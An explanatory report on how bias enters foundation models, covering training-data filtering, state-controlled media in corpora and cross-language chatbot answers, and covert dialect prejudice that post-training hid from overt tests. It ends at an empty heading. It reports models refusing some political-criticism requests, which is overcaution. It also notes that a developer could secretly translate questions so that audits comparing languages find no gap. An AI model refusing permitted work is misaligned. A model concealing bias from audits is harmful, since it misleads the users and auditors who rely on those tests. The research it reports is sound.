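# Undisclosed bias in foundation models: training data, model design and public trust

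## How bias enters a foundation model and what can be disclosed about it

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that its developer, or anyone else with access to it, can adapt to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the definition, and European Union law calls much the same systems general-purpose AI models. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. Their answers can be biased, meaning that they systematically favor or disfavor a group, viewpoint, language or interest. Some of this bias comes from the training text and some from the developer's choices, and people outside the company can rarely see either.

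A bias is undisclosed until someone tells the public about it. Researchers have designed standard documents for describing models (model cards) and datasets (datasheets), and California and the European Union now require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. How much such documents can reveal about a bias depends on where in the model's development it arose and whether anyone has noticed it.

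### The stages of training

Few developers show the whole process. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, does so for its Olmo 3 language models, which it released with their training data, code and intermediate versions. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in order.

Building a foundation model starts with a corpus, the collection of text, images or other data that the model will learn from. The Olmo team took most of its text from web pages and added computer code, Wikipedia, mathematical papers and academic PDFs. Its own crawler found 238 million of these PDFs, obeying websites' requests not to be crawled and not bypassing paywalls. The team then used a language detector to remove PDFs that were not in English. Each of these decisions is easy to defend, and each changes whose writing the model learns from. The data team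 knows which sources it used but often doesn't know who wrote them, because many corpora are built from earlier ones. The mathematical papers in Olmo 3, for example, came from a dataset that had taken them from an earlier dataset. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the origins of such data "often complex, layered, and opaque".

Developers then filter the raw web text, which contains spam, duplicates and broken pages, to remove what they consider worthless. They use fixed rules, such as a minimum length or a list of banned words, and a classifier, a small program that learns from examples people choose and gives each document a quality score. For Olmo 3, the good examples came mostly from collections of chatbot instructions and conversations, along with a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and the bad examples were a sample of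 ordinary web text. High quality therefore meant resemblance to a helpful answer. OpenAI had used a different standard for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with Wikipedia among the examples of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that a reconstruction of that filter gave higher scores to text by authors from cities and from areas with better schooling and more expensive houses.

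Developers filter training text because a cleaner corpus yields a better model on a limited computing budget. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models trained on loosely filtered text overtook those trained on strictly filtered text if they were large enough and trained for long enough. Strict filtering is therefore partly a way of saving money. A developer knows its exact filtering rules but cannot know whose text they remove unless it measures this.

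In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict its corpus one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Text that appears often shapes the model more than text that appears once, so developers deliberately set the proportions of different kinds of text. The Olmo team sorted its web text into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. It trained many small models on different mixtures of topics, used the results to estimate which mixture would do best on a set of benchmark tasks, and adopted that one. The chosen mixture sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software. When the team used a different set of benchmark tasks, a different mixture did best. The choice of tasks therefore determined, before the main training began, what share of the corpus would be about politics or any other topic.

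A shorter training stage followed, on 100 billion tokens, with more than half of the material synthetic. Other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen, generated much of this synthetic text. Bias in those models could pass into Olmo 3, and even a team that publishes everything could not trace it back to the other companies' data.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant by having it imitate sample answers, learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and finally improve by trial and error against a score. Bias can enter through whoever writes the samples, picks the better answer or designs the score. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) argues that post-training often follows North American norms and can push a model further towards a US-centred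 view of the world. Many developers also score answers with a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings, so its errors affect the assistant too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites tests in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Users do not see the rating instructions or the scores, which the developer holds.

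The last step is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before a user's message and that the user normally does not see. One sentence in it can change how the model treats a subject for every user at once, without retraining. At this step the developer knows exactly what it wrote. Many products also run a guardrail, a second model that checks questions and answers and blocks those it classes as unsafe. Here too, someone chooses the list of what counts as unsafe.

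### Kinds of bias

Training data can cover some languages and places thinly without anyone intending harm. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only on American social data that has to recommend privacy rules for Germany. Its advice would probably clash with German expectations, and a reader who did not know the training data could not tell why.

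Stereotypes about a group can enter a model even when the group appears in the training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to judge examples of it from C4, a widely used public corpus of web text. The three found that 24.5% of the examples in the filtered corpus reinforced stereotypes, though this figure is uncertain because they agreed with one another on this question no more than chance would predict. Some of the stereotyped examples came from company accounts on social media that imitated the dialect to sell things, and a model trained on such imitations will reproduce them.

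Political slant can come from the training corpus, from ratings or from a guardrail. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails on sentences from the web, including one that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. All three classed that sentence as unsafe. One of the two people who reviewed a sample of the sentences objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. One sentence is not enough to show that the guardrails are slanted, and the audit did not count verdicts by party. But a guardrail that blocked one side's claims more often than equally heated claims from the other would slant what its users read.

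The same audit also shows preferences set by the developer. Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard, takes its harm categories from Meta's own usage policy. On sentences that had passed every pretraining filter in the study, 68.6% of its "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. MD-Judge, a guardrail whose taxonomy comes from academic research, put 75.1% of its verdicts on the same sentences under representation and toxicity. A company that installs either guardrail also adopts its priorities, though neither set is wrong in itself.

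### Why a bias in one model spreads

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) treats sharing as part of the economics of foundation models, because training one costs so much that it makes sense only if many people use the result. A recruiter's screening tool, a school's tutoring program and a bank's help desk may all run on one model. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the model underneath it, a warning that *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) quotes in its critique of standardised AI methods. A job applicant misjudged by one faulty tool can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the other employers' tools run on the same model.

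Adapted models do not automatically inherit a foundation model's biases. Bommasani and colleagues also hold that such uniformity is avoidable, and that a company adapting a model can add constraints that eliminate an unwanted behaviour. The company can do this only if it knows about the behaviour.

### A filter example with numbers

Suppose that a group of writers accounts for 2% of a corpus of one million documents, so 20,000 documents against 980,000. A quality filter keeps 60% of the group's documents and 90% of the rest. That leaves 12,000 and 882,000. The group's share is now 12,000 out of 894,000, or about 1.3%. In general, a share *s* becomes

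*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*)

where *p* is the filter's pass rate for the group and *q* its pass rate for everyone else. For a small group this comes close to *s* × *p*/*q*, so the ratio of the two pass rates does nearly all the work. Filters also compound. A second one with the same pass rates would bring the group down to 0.9%, less than half of where it began.

Comparing the two pass rates would show this immediately, but a list of sources would not, because the list stays the same when the filter removes documents.

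Something very close to the example happened to C4. It has two public versions, one filtered with a block list of banned words and one not. Deas and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over both. The block list cut the documents labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, so about 63% survived, compared with about 92% of all documents (365 million of 395 million). The dialect's share fell by roughly a third, as in the invented case. Both versions consist entirely of pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, so an honest list of sources would be the same for each.

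The dialect labels in this comparison are rough. When native speakers checked a sample, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and often found lists of search terms or rappers' names instead. The counts therefore overstate how much of the dialect C4 ever contained, and the true pass rate may not be 63%. The block list also partly worked as intended, since the version of C4 without it contained more text that the speakers judged offensive or stereotyped. But the same team found an effect in the same direction on another corpus, where 13 of the 16 automatic filters they tried were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

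Calculating pass rates by group requires knowing who wrote each page, and web text seldom includes that. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, where people and organisations describe themselves, and applied ten published filters to other pages from those sites. One set of rules, from DeepMind's model Gopher, removed 31% of pages from sites in Eastern Asia and 26% from sites in Northern Europe. The gap between subjects was far wider, with 19% of pages removed for law and 47% for a cluster of sites about women's fashion. The team could not test some filters because their developers had described them too vaguely for others to rebuild, or had not described them at all.

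Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish their word lists, along with how often each list flags each group. Such figures are useful only if they are percentages of all sentences that mention the group. Their own audit used only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the list of sexual vocabulary behind the C4 filter flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. These rates do not measure what proportion of all sentences about transgender people a developer would lose.

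### Three meanings of "undisclosed"

Developers know about some biases but don't disclose them. The bias may be recorded in a line of a system prompt, a rating instruction or a poor result on an internal test. Disclosure works best for these biases because publishing the document ends the secrecy, and the developer only has to be persuaded or compelled to publish it.

Other biases have never been measured. The pass rates in the filter example are typical. Unless a team calculated them, the company has no record of them and can truthfully omit them when a law requires it to disclose "known biases". The two remaining remedies are to require developers to measure and publish such biases, or to open the training data so that outsiders can measure them. Deas and colleagues were able to examine twelve open corpora in this way, but not those behind OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3, which their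 developers keep closed.

A bias may also be undetectable until someone invents a test for it. The research that *Dialect vs Demographics* reviews suggests that safety training can suppress a model's reaction to a group's explicit name but leave its reaction to the group's dialect intact. A developer whose tests only named the group would have reported in good faith that it found no bias, and could not have disclosed the problem at that time. But a developer can release its materials so that researchers can examine them with later methods. For example, C4 dates from 2020, and one of the tools that Deas and colleagues used on it, a detector of grammatical features, appeared only in 2022.

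A bias can move between these categories. An undetectable bias becomes an unmeasured one once a good test exists, and a withheld one if a developer runs the test and does not disclose the result.

### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

The possible disclosures differ a good deal in what they reveal.

| Item | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, languages and dates; with the full corpus, the share of any group that outsiders can identify | In a mere summary, the proportions after filtering |
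| Filters | Rules, word lists and, if the developer has calculated them, pass rates by group | How far the losses affect the finished model's answers |
| Training objectives | Which answers the raters and the scoring favoured | Whether training had the intended effect |
| System prompts | The instructions in force on a given day | Any tilt from earlier stages, and later edits |
| Test results | The size of a tilt on the tests chosen | Everything the tests do not cover |

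Different audiences need different disclosures. Researchers who want to audit a model or dataset, which means testing it independently of its developer, need the data itself or broad access to the model. The six trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus are useful to them but not to a parent wondering about a homework helper, who needs a short statement in plain language. Regulators can receive confidential documents that a company would not publish, but the public must then trust the regulator's account of them.

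In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that the evidence that helps hold an institution to account may not help people decide whether to trust it. Her example was the medical consent form, which is complete and protects the hospital, but which many patients who sign it cannot understand. The public, like experts, needs honest information rather than publicity, and its version has to be simple enough to assess.

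### Trust and warranted trust

People may trust a person or system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpts of which Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative (2018) republished, O'Neill argued that the aim should be to place trust well rather than to increase it, since swindlers also profit from trust. To place it well, people need information that they can trace to a source and check. Publishing large amounts of material they cannot check may only add to their uncertainty. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers a similar test, under which trust is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Someone who trusts a chatbot for its attractive screen design would go on trusting it if the model got worse. Their trust is therefore unwarranted,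 even when the answers are right. By this standard, a document succeeds if it makes readers warier of a biased model and fails if it reassures them equally about biased and fair models, however much trust it creates. McKenzie and colleagues add that trust in a foundation model includes trust in the training data, the model and the people who built it. A user may have good reason to believe a developer's account of its system prompt but none to rely on a corpus that the developer has never measured.

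## State-controlled media in the training data

A foundation model can pick up a political bias that its developer did not choose. In many countries the government owns news outlets or tells them what to print, and often puts the material online for free, so developers collect it when they gather text from the web. *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, argues that such text already makes commercial chatbots more favourable to the governments behind it.

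The paper contains six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. The authors chose China because its government controls the media tightly and because they could identify some of the text the government had written. They call this text state-coordinated media and took it from two collections. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles, which an earlier study by several of the authors had classed as following scripts from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Removing duplicates left about 622,000 articles. The authors avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack media they oppose.

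### Finding state text in an open corpus

In the first study, the team searched CulturaX, a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. Its creators built it from cleaned versions of Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied C4. The Chinese part has about 189 million documents. The team split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared these with the sequences in the state-coordinated articles. Their measure is called cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, it equals

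*k* / √(*m* × *n*)

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and *k* is the number they share. The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 100 sequences each reach that score if they share 20. A short article of 100 sequences, copied whole into a web page of 1,000, scores about 0.32, so a page can match even when most of it is about something else.

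Two research assistants checked whether the matches involved copying. Among the weakest matches, which scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, so most matches are sound, though some are false.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate varied widely by subject. Pages that mention football or the weather matched at about the overall rate, but pages that mention political leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. State text is therefore most concentrated in the pages from which a model learns about Chinese politics.

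Most of these pages did not come from the state's own websites. The team could trace only 12.2% of them to a known government or news site, though it probably missed some. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotechnology company's and a machinery manufacturer's. Official wording enters the data partly because some newspapers must carry government scripts, and crawlers copy those pages. The team thinks it enters more often because official phrases spread across the Chinese internet and people repeat them on pages of all kinds. A match therefore shows that a page shares official wording, but usually doesn't show that it reprints an official article.

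The researchers found about 41 times as many documents matching state-controlled media as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This overstated the difference because they identified state media text by its wording but Wikipedia text by its web address, which misses Wikipedia articles copied to other sites. When they also searched for the wording of Wikipedia articles, the ratio fell to 12.

### Memorisation as evidence of hidden training data

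OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so outsiders cannot search them in this way. However, language models memorise a small part of their training data and can sometimes reproduce it word for word. This happens more often with larger models and with passages that were repeated many times in training. A model that correctly continues a distinctive passage was therefore probably trained on it.

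In the second study, the team selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet) and compared the continuation with the real ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. Memorisation is rare in general. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that GPT-J, an open model, can reproduce about 1% of its training data.

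Completing a political slogan would prove little if the slogan were easy to guess, so the team looked up how each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. For 44% of the ordinary web phrases there was only one continuation, often part of a standard copyright notice, compared with about 6% of the state phrases, which were therefore harder to guess. The scoring was generous, since a continuation counted as memorised even if nearly 40% of its characters would have to change to match the real ending. Under a limit of 20%, about half of the completions still counted.

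A model could also have learned a slogan from people quoting it, even if its training data contained no state articles. The team therefore took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half to complete. Together, the five models completed 37 different passages a total of 50 times. One passage reported Xi's telegram to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire at a Moscow airport. This is good evidence that the companies trained their models on some full passages of state-coordinated text. It doesn't show which websites the passages came from or how much of the corpus they make up, and a passage that a model fails to complete may still have been in its training data.

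### Adding state text to an open model

Finding state media text in a corpus does not prove that it changes a model's answers. The ideal test would be to train a large model twice, with and without that text, but this would cost far too much for university researchers. In the third study, the team instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They chose it because it had been trained on very little Chinese text.

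The team trained three versions of Llama 2 on 64,000 examples each. It trained the first on scripted news and the second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. It trained the third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding pages that resembled state-coordinated media. Each version then received the same short post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training.

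All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 examples of it, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy, not an autocracy. The version trained on web pages still called China autocratic, but when asked about local elections, it answered that they were fair and that China had a multi-party system.

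This experiment supports a causal claim, because the versions differed only in their additional training text. The team got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. But we can infer little about ChatGPT or Claude from the size of the effect. The Llama models were trained on the Chinese text last, and recent training text influences models more strongly. *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the team's article for the political science site Good Authority, urges caution for this reason. The effect also weakened when the team did the post-training in Chinese, and commercial models go through far more post-training than these did.

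The shift was largest for questions asked in Chinese. It was smaller in Japanese and smaller still in Korean, which share fewer tokens with Chinese. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, their answers should therefore be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested this prediction. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was originally in Chinese. On questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. The team had registered its plan for this test in advance, so it could not pick the analysis that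 gave the best result.

It then used language models as judges to compare more answers, with 828 prompts about six countries. On questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer in the following share of comparisons.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

In both families, the larger model had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight difference in tone that appeared in every pair would give 100%.

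The researchers had written these questions themselves, and real users might ask different ones. For the fifth study, they took 822 prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again favoured China's leaders and institutions more in Chinese. The team estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat open with a prompt about Chinese politics. About half of the ones it examined asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so any slant could reach other readers.

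For comparison, the team tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer must follow Chinese rules. It gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts, and did so in both languages. A Chinese speaker using an American chatbot has less reason to expect answers that favour China than someone who knows that DeepSeek is Chinese.

### The audit across 37 countries

The sixth study extends the comparison beyond China to 37 countries, including Vietnam, Türkiye, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Each country's media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. Spanish would not qualify, because no single government controls most of what people write in it.

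For each country, the team asked the four models roughly 134 questions about the country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. It then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and other models were sometimes more critical in the national language.

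This result is a correlation across 37 countries, only ten of which fall into the two worst categories of the index. Countries with little press freedom may also differ in wealth or in how much text exists online in their language. The team ruled out one explanation, that models are just more polite in some languages. When it asked the models about the United States instead, the relation with press freedom generally disappeared. It also found the same pattern with five other measures of censorship and media freedom.

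### Other explanations for the language gap

Studies 4 and 5 show that the language of a question changes the answer, since the researchers changed nothing else, but they don't show why. Only the Llama experiment changed the training text, and it used a much smaller model. The researchers accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six together.

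People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, with or without government scripts. The Llama experiment gives this some support, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. But those pages come from an internet where censors remove criticism, so they don't represent free opinion either. Developers can filter out some scripted articles, but if the gap comes from missing criticism, filtering will not bring that criticism back.

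The English answers may also be slanted, so a gap between two languages doesn't show which answers are more accurate. The team partly addressed this in the 37-country audit by replacing English with Spanish and then Chinese as the comparison language. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison was Chinese.

Post-training could also contribute, for example if a developer's safety rules make a model cautious about criticising certain governments. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate...* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a report for *Fortune*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's decisions. Working from Australia, the Board sent ten commercial models identical requests for political criticism. On average the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those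 about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. These large differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter a good deal, although the test compared countries and not languages.

Many chatbots now also search the web before they answer, which can bias an answer even if the training data did not. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, points out in *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) that many large Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free to read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots in 2026 and found that their Mandarin answers cited the Chinese pages of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while their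 English answers never cited Sputnik.

Together, the six studies make it likely that state-controlled media contribute to the gap, but they cannot show how much of it comes from scripted articles, censorship or the developers' own training.

### Tests on the models of 2026

The main comparisons of commercial models were made between November 2023 and early 2025, and the companies have since replaced all the models tested. Co-author Solomon Messing therefore built a companion website where the team repeats the tests with models available when the paper came out, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to its *Model Audit* page, every commercial model still gives more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The *Cross-National Audit* page shows that the relation with press freedom across the 37 countries also remains.

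The new models complete more of the state phrases than the old ones did. Larger models generally memorise more, so this is not surprising, but the page *Memorization Evidence* lists changes in the method that could account for part of the increase. The team instructed only the new models to continue the text without comment. It also allowed them up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and counted a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match. The increase is therefore less certain than the finding that current models can still complete the phrases.

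The repeat of the country audit also differs from the original in leaving out every question that a model refused in either language. The original judged refusals like any other answer. The change matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If those were the most sensitive questions, DeepSeek's result covers only the milder ones.

Similar gaps appear on other subjects. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the balance of three models' answers about the war in Ukraine changes with the language. The differences resemble political divisions between countries, such as those in United Nations votes, but the study did not trace them to training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) examines training data directly, using a collection of 118 million state media articles to identify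 state media in pretraining corpora across 136 countries and 114 languages. State media from countries other than China therefore also end up in the text that models learn from.

### What developers knew and could have published

Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX because its creators had released it, and they could retrain Llama 2 because Meta had released its weights. Meta's paper on Llama 2 also reported how little Chinese was in its training data, so the team knew the model would make a good starting point. They had no such information for GPT and Claude, and had to use memorised phrases and differences between languages to infer what data the companies had used.

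A developer could run the first study's text comparison on its own corpus and publish the share of matches for each language and political topic, without releasing the corpus. This would show how much state-coordinated text the model was trained on, at least of the kinds that researchers can recognise. A list of the websites in the corpus would not show this. In CulturaX, about seven out of eight matched documents came from sites that the team could not identify as government or news sites, and a reader of the list would not suspect that a machinery manufacturer's site, for example, contained party slogans.

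A developer could test whether the state text changes answers by training two small models, one on its normal corpus and one on the same corpus without the matched documents, then putting both through its usual post-training and asking them the same questions in several languages. Developers already compare small models to choose their data mixtures, as the Olmo team did. The results would be more informative than the Llama experiment because the state text would be mixed in with the rest of the corpus and the models would go through the developer's real post-training. The effect in small models might still differ from the effect in the finished product, so the developer could also publish the finished model's results for each language.

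Nobody has shown that any developer wanted this bias, and the paper's authors believe the influence has so far been unintentional, on the part of governments as well. It is less clear whether the companies knew about it. Osmonbekov asked four of them for comment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply, and Meta declined. The risk was already known. Two of the paper's authors, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had published a study in 2021 on what censored online encyclopedias mean for language models, and by 2024 other researchers had reported differences between GPT models' political answers in Chinese and English. A developer that had not measured the gap by then could easily have done so by asking the same questions in both languages. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies never ran this test or ran it and did not publish the results.

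Tests of political neutrality can miss bias from state-controlled media if they use only English. Osmonbekov notes that Anthropic has reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness. A Chinese-speaking user can learn something from such a score only if the test included questions in Chinese.

None of the six studies measured whether people trust the answers. The researchers worry that a chatbot separates a government's message from its source. Someone who reads an article by Xinhua, China's state news agency, can see who published it and take that into account. When Claude or ChatGPT makes the same claim, the publisher's name is missing, and a person who asks in only one language never sees that the answer would be different in another. Published results for each language would give users a reason to be more careful with answers about China's leaders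 while trusting the model as before on topics such as the weather.

A developer could also close the gap without removing its cause, the state text in the training data. According to the paper, a company could secretly translate every question into another language before the model answers it. The answers in Chinese and English would then agree, and a test that compares them would find no difference.

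## Dialect prejudice that ordinary bias tests missed

Post-training can hide a bias without removing it, even when the developer wants it gone. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, described such a case in models up to GPT-4. When they asked the newest of these models about Black people, the strongest associations were all positive. But when they showed the same models text in African American English (also called African American Language) without mentioning race, the models associated the writer with words such as "lazy". Bias is called overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names a group, and covert when it appears only in response to an indirect cue such as dialect, whether or not anyone is concealing it.

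### Matched guise probing

The test adapts an older method for studying people. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes a classic version in which a bilingual speaker reads the same text in French and in English, and listeners rate how likable the speaker is. Because the speaker and the content stay the same, any difference in the ratings comes from the language.

Hofmann and colleagues replaced the recordings with tweets and the listeners with language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardised American English, the variety taught in schools. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The team put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave each adjective on a list of being the next word.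 A language model calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens before it produces one, so the model did not have to write an answer.

The association between an adjective *x* and the dialect is then

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log( *P*(*x* | *a*ᵢ) / *P*(*x* | *s*ᵢ) )

where *n* is the number of pairs, *a*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the dialect and standard versions of pair *i*, each inside the prompt, and *P* is the probability that the model continues with *x*. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English, and a negative score means the opposite.

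Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.003 after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.002 after the standard version. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. If the probabilities for a second pair of tweets were 0.002 and 0.0025, the logarithm would be about −0.22, and the average of the two logarithms would be about 0.09. The logarithm depends only on the ratio, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 would also give 0.41, even though the model would be a hundred times as likely to use the word.

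Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's predictions, so the team used several prompts. It also ran the test on 2,000 unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The two sets of texts gave similar results, and the published averages combine them. The team tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, RoBERTa from Facebook and T5 from Google.

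### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies published in 1933, 1951 and 1969. Participants were given a list of adjectives and chose the five they thought best described an ethnic group. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012. Over the decades, the answers about African Americans became more positive.

The models' covert associations agreed most with the answers from 1933 and agreed with those from 2012 hardly more than chance would predict. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect, and were also among the five that people chose in 1933 and 1951. People in those years also chose some positive words, such as "musical" and "loyal", but these models' top five had none. The paper therefore calls the models' stereotypes more negative than any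 that experiments have recorded in people. However, the comparison is uneven, because the participants gave their opinions of African Americans openly, while the models reacted to a dialect. The students of 1933 never took a covert test, which might have produced more negative answers than the ones they wrote down.

To study employment, the team replaced the adjectives with occupations. The models associated African American English most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have less prestige in a survey of Americans, though the strength of the association accounted for only 19% of the variation in prestige.

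The team then invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet, presented as the defendant's statement. When the crime was unspecified, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard variety. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. To get these figures, the team corrected for how likely each model was to give each verdict with no statement at all, then counted the verdict with the higher corrected probability. The percentages therefore show which way the statement pushed the model, not how often it would have written "death". Defendants who used African American English fared worse with every model in the first experiment, which left out T5 for technical reasons, and with every model except T5 in the second.

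The team tested Appalachian English and standard text with artificial errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", also triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

### What human feedback changed

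GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models in the main experiments that had been post-trained with human ratings. To see what this training did, the team compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which had not received it. They scored the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans, using people's ratings of how favourable each word is, from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
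|---|---|---|
| The word "Black" | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved a great deal, while the small change in the covert ones could easily be chance. The comparison is good evidence but not proof, because outsiders cannot confirm that human feedback was the only difference between the two models. The increase in the strength of covert prejudice was not statistically significant, so the paper's figures do not support its claim, made in places, that training with human feedback makes this prejudice stronger. The gap between overt and covert bias grew because the overt answers got better.

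Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because people recognise overt racism, so developers filter it from the corpus and raters mark it down. But the common datasets for human feedback had no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Reward models may add to the problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models often scored text in African American Language lower and steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user had written in the dialect.

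This matters for disclosure because developers usually tested for overt bias. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 showed no bias on three leading benchmarks but showed bias on a test of word associations. A model card with only those three scores would have been truthful but would have given readers an unwarranted reason to trust the model's judgements of people. The problem extends beyond dialect. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models show no bias when asked directly but usually pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

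A test that looks for hostile language can miss stereotypes. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini wrote stereotyped portrayals of African Americans in an extremely positive tone. A score based on tone would rate such text as good.

### Tests of 2025 and 2026

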